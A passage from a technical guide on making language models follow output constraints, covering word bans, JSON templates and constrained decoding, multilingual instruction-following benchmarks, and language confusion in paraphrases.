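Candussio and colleagues reduced each forbidden word to its stem, the part that its forms share, and blocked every token that began with a stem or formed the beginning of one. This covers most endings but can block far too much. On one card, the forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", an exclamation of surprise. The software treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden words too, and blocked 2,171 tokens, including parts of harmless words such as "larghezza" (width). Checking finished words instead of fragments avoids most of this damage. The near-perfect results for blocking also depend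 on the stemming software. The researchers used the same tools to enforce the ban and to count violations, so a form that the tools didn't recognise would have been neither blocked nor counted.

Checking for single words misses some forms. The German verb "einräumen" (to admit) splits in a main clause, so "the mayor finally admitted" becomes "der Bürgermeister räumte schließlich ein". Neither part is enough to identify the verb, because "räumte" can also mean "cleared" and "ein" is the ordinary word for "a". To catch the verb, the developer needs a pattern that matches both parts in the same clause. Testing such patterns on a few hundred ordinary texts first would show how many acceptable sentences they reject.

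## How reliably do models follow an output template?

Software that processes paraphrases needs them in a fixed form, such as the JSON object with one field in the running example. A JSON parser, the program that reads the object, rejects some faulty outputs and accepts others:

| Failure | Example | Does a JSON parser reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the object | Here is your paraphrase: {"paraphrase": "The reform had failed."} | Yes |
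| Broken JSON | {"paraphrase": "The "reform" had failed."} | Yes |
| Wrong number of variants | One paraphrase where the prompt asked for two | No |
| Altered placeholder | "{NAME} admitted it" becomes "{Name} conceded it" | No |
| Bad paraphrase in a valid object | {"paraphrase": "The reform had succeeded."} | No |

In the second row, the quotation mark before "reform" ends the string too early. JSON requires a backslash before every quotation mark inside a string.

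If the model changes even one capital letter in a placeholder, such as a slot in one of Buscemi and colleagues' test questions, the software that fills it in may no longer find it. A simple program can catch such changes by comparing the placeholders in the source text with those in the paraphrase.

### How often templates fail

*Learning from Many Voices* (Wu, Wieting and Smith, 2026) reports how often models failed to return the number of paraphrases requested. The study used one English translation of each of 34,864 paragraphs from French literature. For each one, the user's message asked three open models for a JSON object with an exact copy of the paragraph and two paraphrases. Gemma 3 27B returned one paraphrase instead of two for 2 paragraphs, Qwen3 30B for 54 (0.15 percent) and Mistral Small 3.2 for 1,959 (5.6 percent). Another 85 of Mistral's outputs contained nothing usable. On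 a second set of 4,517 paragraphs, Gemma never returned a single paraphrase instead of two, Qwen did so once and Mistral 220 times. Mistral also produced 7 unusable outputs on this set.

The researchers calculated these figures after rerunning outputs that had hit the length limit and recovering what they could from objects that didn't parse, so more outputs must have broken the template at first than the figures show. The template in Gemma's prompt, as printed in the paper, lacks a comma and is therefore invalid JSON. Unless this is just a printing error, Gemma did best despite a faulty example.

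A model's reliability on one task is a poor predictor of its reliability on another. When the same three models were asked to translate French paragraphs into English and return a JSON object with a single field, 99.5 percent of Gemma's outputs were usable, compared with 75.9 percent of Qwen's and 52.9 percent of Mistral's. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 99.9 or 100 percent, but their prompt asked for plain text, so this doesn't show that they handle JSON better.

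In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, with the template in the system prompt. The models answered questions in three steps, each with its own template and rules, such as a maximum of 400 characters for the answer. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, but difficult cases count several times because the software repeated failed attempts. The models differed greatly. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 3.04 attempts for the three steps, close to the minimum of three, while Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96.

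In 681 of the failures, the model had put the object in a code fence, the rows of three backticks that chat programs use to display code. Deleting the fence made only 48 percent of these outputs valid. Most of the others also broke a length limit, an error that the parser's message did not include. If a developer adds "no code fences" to the system prompt, the reported number of length errors may therefore rise even though the texts are no longer than before.

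Some failures are harmless. In *CineSubBench* (2026), a test based on film subtitles, 7.0 percent of Qwen3 235B's outputs on an Arabic task and 1.5 percent of Llama 4 Scout's on an English task had structural faults. Formatting repairs recovered all of these outputs without changing the wording. The models and tasks differ, so the two figures don't show whether Arabic is harder.

### How constrained decoding enforces a template

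Constrained decoding suits JSON well, because the rules of the format determine what may come next at every point. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid object, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. This step is called masking. In the notation of Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, slightly simplified, the new probability of an allowed token is

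q(yₜ) = p(yₜ) / αₜ

where p(yₜ) is the model's own probability for the token at step t, given everything before it, and αₜ is the sum of p over all allowed tokens. If αₜ is close to 1, masking changes almost nothing. If it is small, the software is forcing the model to write something it considered unlikely.

For the running example, with invented values for α and some steps combined, generation might go like this:

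| Output so far | What may come next | α | What masking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | { | 0.10 | "Here is your paraphrase", a code fence |
| { | "paraphrase": | 0.97 | Any other field name |
| {"paraphrase": | An opening quotation mark | 0.99 | A number or a list |
| {"paraphrase": "The mayor | Almost any text, or a closing quotation mark | 1.00 | Almost nothing |
| {"paraphrase": "The mayor … failed." | } | 0.95 | A second field |
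| The complete object | The end of the output | 0.90 | A closing remark |

Masking rules out opening remarks, code fences and broken JSON. A stricter template can also require two paraphrases, a minimum length or a particular placeholder, but programs differ in which of these rules they support.

The template barely restricts what the model writes inside the quotation marks. It accepts an empty text, an unchanged copy of the source text, "The reckless mayor did a splendid job" or a German sentence such as "Der Bürgermeister räumte ein, dass die Reform gescheitert war". A developer could forbid Cyrillic letters, but no rule about letters can distinguish English from German, a neutral tone from a hostile one or a faithful paraphrase from a false one.

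Even with masking, an output can be invalid if it reaches its length limit before the closing brace. This may explain why, in one large comparison, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 percent to only 92.2 percent.

### Does a template make the text worse?

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) define the "format tax" as the difference between a model's performance when it answers freely and when it has to use a format. To find the cause, they tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt plus masking.

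The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, test and format, and in 36 of these it was present without masking. Longer explanations of the format and worked examples in the prompt did not remove most of the loss.

The format may lower accuracy by making models write less. About 71 percent of the answers written in the format were shorter than those written without it, and correct answers most often became wrong where length changed most, whether it grew or shrank. A developer can check for this by comparing the length of paraphrases written with and without the template.

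Newer closed models mostly did not have this problem. With a format request but no masking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano were on average 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than when they answered freely. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Masking could still lower accuracy in unusual formats. When the software enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics and wrote placeholder answers such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with JSON, perhaps because the model's training focused on that format.

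Writing tasks are closer to paraphrasing. Lee and colleagues gave five models 500 open-ended writing tasks, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, scored the texts from 0 to 100. When the models had to write directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, their scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points, with an average drop of 9.6. The average drop was still 8.7 points after the researchers removed the markup, so the markup alone did not cause the lower scores.

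This result has limits for a developer who wants paraphrases in JSON, because LaTeX requires far more markup than a one-field JSON object and the published writing scores don't include JSON. The writing test also included none of the newer closed models, so their good results apply only to questions with a right answer.

Other measurements suggest that masking is the main cause of the accuracy loss. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking three open models for JSON had effects on accuracy ranging from a 5.7-point loss to a 3.4-point gain. Adding masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The loss evidently depends on the model, so it is worth testing with and without masking before enforcing a template.

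### Can masking do harm if the prompt stays the same?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking is harmless in a fair comparison. The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without it. Let y* be the right answer, written in the required form. Its probability with masking is its original probability divided by the α of every step:

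q(y*) = p(y*) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ) ≥ p(y*)

No α is greater than 1, so masking never makes the right answer less probable. With the values in the table above, the product is about 0.08, so masking makes that output about twelve times as probable.

The proof assumes that the right answer satisfies the constraint. A template can violate this assumption without the developer noticing. If the software enforces a limit of 50 characters, for example, the model can't finish "The mayor eventually acknowledged that the reform had failed" and might have to stop after "reform". Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of such a violation on the classification of film reviews. The prompt asked four small Qwen models for the labels "Positive" or "Negative", but the software allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

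The studies also differ in what they count as a right answer, which explains much of the dispute. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in a code fence as wrong, because neither the prompt nor the template allows the fence. Lee and colleagues count a faulty output as right if they can extract the correct answer from it. Under the stricter rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0 percent on school mathematics in JSON without masking, since almost none of its outputs parsed, and 86.7 percent when the software enforced both the template and a numerical answer. Enforcing the template changed little where a model already followed it. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 75.6 percent on a letter puzzle with and without enforcement.

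Masking should therefore help a developer whose software rejects every faulty object. If the software can recover the text from a faulty object, masking helps less and may make the results slightly worse. Both papers attribute most of the difference between free and formatted answers to what the prompt asks for.

### What changes when many paraphrases are right

Unlike a mathematics problem with one right answer, a sentence has many good paraphrases. The inequality still holds for the total probability of the good paraphrases that fit the template, because masking makes none of them less probable. But masking can increase the probability of a bad paraphrase much more than that of a good one. As Reddy and colleagues point out, it divides the probability of each valid output by that output's own product of α values, so outputs that pass through an unlikely forced step gain the most.

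In the running example, the opening steps are the same for every paraphrase, so they don't favour any of them. The trouble starts when a quotation mark appears inside the text. Suppose the model has written "The mayor acknowledged that the" and wants to put "reform" in quotation marks to keep the writer's doubt. It forgets the backslash with a probability of 5 percent. The software treats the quotation mark as the end of the text and now allows only the closing brace, to which the model gives a probability of 1 percent. The result is

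{"paraphrase": "The mayor acknowledged that the "}

From that point on, the probability of this cut-off sentence is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent, without masking and 5 percent with it. The figures are invented, but they show how masking can hide a failure. The forgotten backslash would otherwise nearly always produce broken JSON, which the parser rejects. Masking keeps the JSON valid, so the parser accepts half a sentence.

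### Valid objects with wrong content

In experiments on small models, enforcing a format also replaced visible errors with hidden ones. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. When only the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5 percent of the outputs were valid and 19.7 percent contained the right answer. When software forced the output to be a JSON object with only an answer field, all outputs were valid but 11.0 percent were right.

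Masking barely changed the share of outputs that were both valid and correct, which went from 12.0 to 11.0 percent, but it raised the share that were valid and wrong from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. A developer who checks only whether outputs parse would miss these errors. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with masking because it had been very poor at writing JSON on its own.

In a second test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned requests for meetings into calendar entries. All of its entries were valid with and without masking, but with masking the share of correct entries fell from 91.5 percent to 48.0 percent. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry of 180 minutes.

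This is consistent with the inequality if the enforced template was narrower than the check that followed, even though the model already wrote valid entries without masking. That is possible because software for constrained decoding often fixes the order of the fields or the spacing, whereas a validator usually accepts any order. Masking could then have excluded the form in which the model would have given the right duration. Ray's results with SmolLM2 also changed with the software that ran the model, so a developer should test the complete system and not just the model.

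Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, got more favourable results with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Masking made every output valid and usually improved the content. The score of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, rose from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. However, the test had only 14 tasks, and several of the original errors were errors of form, such as a price written as text instead of a number. Masking corrects such errors directly, but it can't do Ray's arithmetic. The scoring was also generous. Llama 3.2 1B received full marks on an email-writing task for a message whose text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

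Outputs that follow a template can still be wrong, though larger models make fewer of these errors. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders. With an enforced template, all outputs from GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 2 2B were valid, but 81.3 percent of GPT-OSS 120B's outputs were right, compared with 2.0 percent of Gemma 2 2B's. When only the prompt described the template, GPT-OSS 120B got 83.0 percent right.

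In Wu, Wieting and Smith's study, Gemma's paraphrases had almost no formatting errors but were of limited use as training data. The researchers trained the translation model mT5 on human translations, with and without the paraphrases, and used BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how much its output overlapped with human reference translations. For French books, adding the paraphrases raised the score from 41.4 to 42.0, while adding more human translations instead raised it to 44.3. For Russian books, adding the paraphrases lowered the score from 31.9 to 18.9. The researchers suspect that the paraphrases contained errors and departed from the original translations, and a parser can detect neither problem.

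### Writing first and formatting afterwards

If asking for a format causes most of the loss, the model can answer first and format the answer later. Lee and colleagues tested this with two calls. The first asked for a free-form answer without mentioning the format, and the second asked the model to put that answer into the required format.

In the writing test, a second call cut the average loss from 9.6 to 3.9 points, or by about 60 percent. In the reasoning tests, it raised average accuracy from about 5 points below the free answers to about 2 points above them. Two calls were significantly more accurate than one in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2. They use about twice as many tokens.

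A model can reason and then write the formatted answer in a single call. This worked well for mathematics but not for writing, where the models still lost an average of 10.7 points when they wrote directly in LaTeX. A model can work out the answer to a problem while reasoning, but it may still have to choose the wording of a text as it writes.

Reddy and colleagues combine the two-step method with masking. The model first writes a free draft, which stays in the input while masking enforces the template. The draft makes the required tokens more probable, which brings α closer to 1. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. With masking alone, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, but when it wrote a draft first, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the share of outputs that were both valid and right rose from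 32.9 to 43.5 percent. Much of this gain probably comes from working out the answer in the draft. Paraphrasing requires less working out, so the gain may be smaller.

For paraphrasing, the second step often doesn't need a model. If the template has one field, ordinary software can put the finished text into the object and add any missing backslashes. When Ray used a program to repackage the calendar entries that the model had written without masking, the share of correct ones stayed at 91.5 percent. For two variants, the developer can call the model twice and combine the results in software.

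If the model writes "Here is your paraphrase:", a program that packages the text will include that remark, and the parser will accept the result. The software therefore has to remove such remarks first. If a model does the packaging, it may reword the text again, and repeated paraphrasing made medical sentences sound more certain in the experiment by Belem and colleagues. The developer can rule out rewording by having a program check that the text in the object matches the first output character for character.

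## How much worse are instructions followed outside English?

Most of the compliance rates for bans and templates come from English prompts. In other languages, the best models of 2025 lost a few percentage points, while some small ones lost more than half their score. Part of the measured loss comes from the tests themselves.

### Scoring constraints and scoring prompts

Most of the tests are based on IFEval, an English test introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts, each containing a task and one to three constraints that a program checks, such as a maximum number of words, a forbidden word or an answer in JSON.

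As of November 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6 percent of constraints (the instruction-level score) and satisfied every constraint in 76.9 percent of prompts (the prompt-level score).

The difference is about what chance would produce. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, count 305 IFEval prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, whatever happens to the others, its expected prompt-level score is

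(305 × p + 179 × p² + 57 × p³) / 541

With p = 0.836, this gives 76.4 percent. At the same rate, a paraphrase would meet all five constraints in a five-constraint prompt only 41 percent of the time. The prompt-level score is therefore closer to what a developer needs, although it doesn't measure whether the meaning is preserved.

Both scores have a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes asterisks, the first line or the last line, so an opening line such as "Here is your paraphrase:" doesn't by itself make an answer fail.

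### The gap in 14 Indic languages

In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) translated IFEval into 14 South Asian languages and adapted it, for instance by replacing the US president with the Indian prime minister. One native speaker per language checked the prompts. The table gives prompt-level scores (in percent, with loose scoring) for the 321 prompts that passed this check in every language.

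| Model | English | Average of 14 languages | Hindi | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 60.1 | 75.1 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 53.6 | 32.4 |

GPT-5's six-point loss more than doubled its failure rate, from 5.0 to 11.1 percent. A model's English score is also a poor predictor of its performance in other languages. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B score about the same in English but differ by 22 points on the Indic average. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their scores by roughly 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap with English, except in the smallest model.

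The models followed constraints on format, such as JSON or a number of bullet points, best. They had much more trouble including required words. They also did badly when a prompt in an Indic language required an answer in English. In Hindi, the easiest of the 14 languages, they scored 28 points lower than in English on such prompts and 11 to 16 points lower on the other kinds of constraint. Some models continued in Hindi, while others switched to English but ignored a rule about capital letters.

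A second set of prompts avoids translation. Jayakumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 existing texts in each language and had it write prompts that would fit them. This native set covers only six kinds of constraint, all of which translate badly, such as sentence counts and the first word of the answer. GPT-5 averaged 75.9 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B (64.1) scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro (62.6), so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of constraints and prompts. The set has no English version, so it can't be used to measure the gap between English and other languages.

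Native prompts can also be badly designed. One in Kannada calls for a dialogue in which an official stresses that nobody may use the word "building", but also forbids that word anywhere in the dialogue.

### Thirty languages and a strange result for Polish

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier in 30 languages. The table shows two of them. Each figure is the average of the strict and loose scores at both levels, in percent.

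| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.3 | 71.4 |
| French | 87.3 | 53.9 |
| German | 84.4 | 51.0 |
| Swahili | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Nepali | 80.2 | 22.1 |
| Polish | 74.5 | 37.9 |
| Yoruba | 62.3 | 16.3 |

As in the Indic test, the weaker model loses far more. Zeng and colleagues write that even Claude scores only 50 to 60 percent in languages with little training text, such as Nepali and Kazakh, but in their own results it scores 80.2 percent in Nepali and 75.6 percent in Kazakh. Only its Yoruba score comes close to the range they give.

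Claude and GPT-4o both did worse in Polish than in Swahili (73.0 against 79.3 percent for GPT-4o), although models are trained on far more Polish text. Complicated grammar is an unlikely explanation, because Claude scored 80.9 percent in both Czech and Russian, which have similarly complex word endings. A problem with the Polish prompts or the program that checks the answers may explain the low scores.

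Published averages hide such differences. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 1,667 tasks across 23 languages. Qwen reports its models' MaXIFE results as one average over 23 settings, including English, so a developer who needs Polish or Yoruba can't tell how well the models do in either language.

### Required words and forbidden words

Models avoided forbidden words more reliably than they included required ones in both of these tests. Jayakumar and colleagues give no figures for the difference. In the 30-language test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 95.8 percent of the bans and 85.1 percent of the requirements, while Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 82.9 and 48.2 percent. Dussolle and colleagues found the reverse in English, French, Japanese and Spanish, where models obeyed 84.1 percent of the bans and 89.6 percent of the requirements, but their test has only 25 prompts of each kind outside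 English.

Inflection may exaggerate the difference. If the program looks only for the Hindi word "laṛkā" (boy), a sentence with the inflected form "laṛke" fails when the word is required and passes when it is forbidden. Inflection can't be the whole explanation, because Vasileva found the same pattern in English.

A prompt that tells the model to keep a technical term makes that word required in the paraphrase. If the language inflects nouns, the developer should list the permitted forms or require only the stem.

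### Rules that English doesn't have

Dussolle and colleagues wrote new prompts in French, Japanese and Spanish. They kept most of IFEval's constraints and added some specific to each language. The table shows the percentage of constraints that each of two models, out of the eight tested, satisfied under strict scoring. The English column comes from the original IFEval.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Japanese |
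|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 |

The prompts differ between languages, so the higher Spanish and French scores don't prove that o1 follows instructions better in those languages. o1's lower score in Japanese comes mostly from the constraints added for that language. In Japanese, it scored 84.8 percent on the constraints taken from IFEval, nearly its English score, but 61.4 percent on those specific to Japanese.

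Many of these rules concern scripts. Japanese combines Chinese characters (kanji) with two syllabic scripts, hiragana and katakana, and uses katakana mainly for foreign names and loanwords. The eight models obeyed a ban on katakana in 14.3 percent of their answers. When o1 had to introduce an African instrument without katakana, it wrote "djembe" in hiragana but left "Africa", "rhythm" and "communication" in katakana. The test has just seven prompts with this rule, so the exact rate means little, but the results show that models often keep a word's usual spelling even when told not to.

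Other rules conflicted with the content. One French prompt asked which hormone declines during menopause and banned the letter "œ". GPT-4o broke the rule by giving the correct answer, "œstrogène". In another prompt, o1-mini had to describe a meeting of two historical figures without using accents, and it wrote the English word "creativity" in the middle of a French sentence. No model used the Spanish letter "ñ" exactly as often as instructed. Few paraphrasing prompts need such rules, but a publisher might well want Japanese text without katakana, or Serbian text only in Latin letters.

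Newer models do better. For *CAPITU*, Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 prompts in Brazilian Portuguese about classic novels. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning satisfied every constraint in 98.5 percent of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 73.5 percent. On prompts with three or four constraints, the scores were 96.7 percent for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, 81.7 percent for GPT-5.2 without it, and 46.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaged over all 18 models, bans were the easiest constraints (99.1 percent) and exact word counts the hardest (21.1 percent). Models met a required minimum of words ending in "-inho" or "-inha", the Portuguese diminutives, 67.8 percent of the time. The test has no English counterpart, but GPT-5.2's 98.5 percent leaves little room for a higher score in English.

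### When the test is wrong

Of IFEval's 834 constraints, 89 concern capital letters, which Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese don't have. Dussolle and colleagues dropped them for Japanese, while Jayakumar and colleagues kept them but added "Respond in English" to the prompts. A model given such a prompt in Hindi has to switch to English as well as follow the rule about capitals. This extra demand accounts for part of the gap between English and Hindi, but it doesn't arise when a model paraphrases a text in its original language.

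Translation adds errors of its own. Jayakumar and colleagues give several examples from their first automatic translations into Hindi:

- An English prompt required both "mom" and "mother". Both became the same Hindi word, so one word could satisfy two constraints.
- A prompt asked for a summary in XML with fewer than four sentences. The translation contained only the text to summarise, and the task had disappeared.
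- A prompt asked for a German translation of a Chinese sentence without the word "heute" (today). The software turned both the Chinese sentence and "heute" into Hindi, which made the ban meaningless.

To prevent such errors, they first translated the required and forbidden words, inserted them into the English prompt and then translated the rest. Native speakers still had to correct the words in 5 of 200 prompts in Malayalam and Urdu, and in 61 of 200 in Sanskrit.

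In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), people who checked the translations also had to flag constraints that are meaningless in the target language. In *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), the developers of a Finnish model simply machine-translated IFEval with DeepL and left out the 31 prompts that required an answer in another language. Even a flawless translation can change the score, because compliance can vary substantially with the wording of a constraint, according to evidence cited in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026).

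Zeng and colleagues tested how much translation errors distort the results by comparing plain machine translations with versions that people had corrected and adapted to the local culture, in five languages. According to their abstract, machine translation understates accuracy by 7 to 22 percent, but the detailed results show a smaller and less regular effect. Averaged over 25 models, the prompt-level score was 2.5 points higher with the adapted prompts in Arabic, 2.4 in Yoruba and 1.6 in Chinese, but about 1 point lower in Spanish and Malay. The largest gain in the instruction-level score was 7.8 points, in Spanish, even though the prompt-level score fell there. In Yoruba, adapted prompts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt-level score by 7.1 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 5.1.

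The mixed result is plausible because a bad translation can make a prompt impossible to follow by losing the task, or easier by merging "mom" and "mother" into one word. Bad translation makes a test unreliable, but it doesn't always lower the models' scores. It also can't explain most of the 43-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B, since Jayakumar and colleagues had already removed the prompts their annotators rejected.

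### One word limit in three languages

Suppose the system prompt limits the paraphrase of the sentence about the mayor to ten words. A simple program checks the limit by splitting the paraphrase at the spaces and counting the pieces.

| Language | Paraphrase | Pieces between spaces |
|---|---|---|
| English | The mayor eventually acknowledged that the reform had failed. | 9 |
| Hindi | महापौर ने आखिरकार माना कि सुधार विफल रहा। | 8 |
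| Chinese | 市长最终承认改革失败了。 | 1 |

All three pass, but the Chinese sentence passes only because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. A whole page of Chinese could pass for the same reason, and a ten-word minimum would reject nearly every good Chinese paraphrase.

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts words in English and characters in Chinese. By that count the Chinese paraphrase has 11 characters and breaks the limit, although a program that splits Chinese text into words would find about six. The developer has to set a separate limit for Chinese in characters and state that limit in the prompt. Otherwise the model may write ten words when the program allows only ten characters.

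Hindi sentences end with a vertical stroke, not a full stop, so a program that looks for full stops can count a whole paragraph as one sentence. For this reason, Jayakumar and colleagues replaced IFEval's English software with a library for Indic scripts. Commas and quotation marks also vary between languages. Chinese has a wide comma and a second one for lists, so a ban on commas that covers only the English one misses both. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test in six languages with checks adapted to the local forms of these marks.

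### Few of the tasks are paraphrases

Most tasks in IFEval and its successors involve writing new text, such as an essay or a poem, and the constraints are usually in the user's message. The native part of the Indic test comes closer to paraphrasing, since two of its 16 task types are formal and informal rewriting. In a Gujarati example, a news editor wants a repetitive draft about a viral video of a food vendor and a cobbler rewritten as one formal paragraph. The program checks only the number of paragraphs, so a version that left out the cobbler would receive full marks.

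Translation is closer to paraphrasing, because a source text determines the content. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on translation under constraints in seven languages. The models' rankings on general tests of instruction following correlated only weakly with their behaviour in translation. The hardest constraints were structured formats and glossaries, which prescribe how to translate certain terms. If paraphrasing is similar, a model's rank on an IFEval-style test is a weak reason to choose it, even if the test covers the right language.

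Only one of the examples Zeng and colleagues give is a real paraphrase. The Spanish prompt asks for a new version of "Lancé mi copla al viento de Levante" (I threw my verse to the Levante wind), with the whole answer in double quotation marks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Al viento de Levante arrojé mi copla", which changes the verb and the word order but keeps the meaning. In Llama 3.3 70B's version, the speaker lets their song be heard, carried by the wind, which changes the tense and loses the throwing. Zeng and colleagues mark both answers wrong for breaking the rule about quotation marks, so they receive the same score although only Claude's is a good paraphrase. Both answers appear in double quotation marks in the paper, but the original outputs may have contained a different kind of mark or some extra text.

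## Why do outputs slip into the wrong language?

A paraphrase can follow every rule about wording, length and format and still be in the wrong language. Language confusion is output that is wholly or partly in a language other than the one required. Suppose that the source text about the mayor is in German and the system prompt is in English. The confusion can then affect the whole answer, one line or a single word:

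| Level | Possible output | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | "The mayor eventually acknowledged that the reform had failed." | A language-identification program |
| Line | "Here is your paraphrase:", then a correct German sentence | The same program, run on each line |
| Word | "Der Bürgermeister räumte ein, dass die Reform ein failure war." | A reader or a German word list |

Single words in the wrong language are easier to detect when the intended language has its own script, because a program can look for the wrong characters. This doesn't work for French or German. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had the small open model Llama 3 8B summarise news articles in eight languages. Without an instruction about the language, 40.6 percent of the summaries meant to be in French were in the wrong language. But checking the characters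 flagged only 0.24 percent of the tokens, since French and English use mostly the same letters.

Published rates also depend on the counting method. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) defines the "line-level pass rate" as the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses the same definition, but *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the share of lines in the right language. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure that fails an answer for a single foreign word. In a hypothetical case where 99.5 percent of words are right and errors are independent, only 61 percent of 100-word answers would pass this measure.

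### Where a switch begins

Nie and colleagues call the first token in the wrong language a "confusion point". To measure its effect, they asked Llama 3 8B everyday questions, such as what concrete is made of, in 15 languages. Only 36.5 percent of the answers were entirely in the right language. They then replaced the first wrong token in each faulty answer with the token chosen by a version of the model trained on more languages. This raised that share to 68.9 percent, because an English word at the start of a sentence makes further English words more likely.

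The researchers also estimated which tokens the model favoured at each layer. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers even when the answer was correct. In the last few layers, tokens of the required language overtook them in correct answers but not in faulty ones. Rana found that bans on words also take effect in the late layers.

Ordinary training may not discourage mixing. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, followed two families of small models through their initial training. Answers entirely in Korean became more probable, but so did answers that mixed languages.

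Another cause lies in how the model scores tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, write a token's raw score as

score = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos(h, e)

where h is the model's internal state, e is the token's vector, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A longer vector gives a token an advantage even if it fits the context no better. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74 percent of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the 5 percent with the longest vectors, compared with 0.14 percent of tokens from less common scripts. This helps explain Chinese characters in a Hebrew sentence, but not switches between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

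### Why less randomness doesn't cure it

Zhang and colleagues studied confusion points while Qwen3-8B translated English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used a slightly broader definition, counting every step where the model could sample a token in a different language from the previous one. The most likely token was in the wrong language at 56.74 percent of these points, but a token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29 percent of them.

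A lower temperature favours whichever token is already ahead. Suppose a Russian paraphrase has reached "Мэр признал, что" (The mayor admitted that), and the model gives the next token these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Latin letters blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| reform | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| реформа (reform) | 40% | 38% | 80% |
| это (this) | 10% | 2% | 20% |

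At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the English word more likely. Blocking Latin letters removes the English word and leaves two good candidates.

The results fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B put Chinese or Japanese characters in 4.5 percent of its translations. Always choosing the most likely token lowered this only to 4.2 percent, as did a prompt that explained language confusion and gave an example. A program that blocked tokens based on their writing system reduced it to 0.1 percent.

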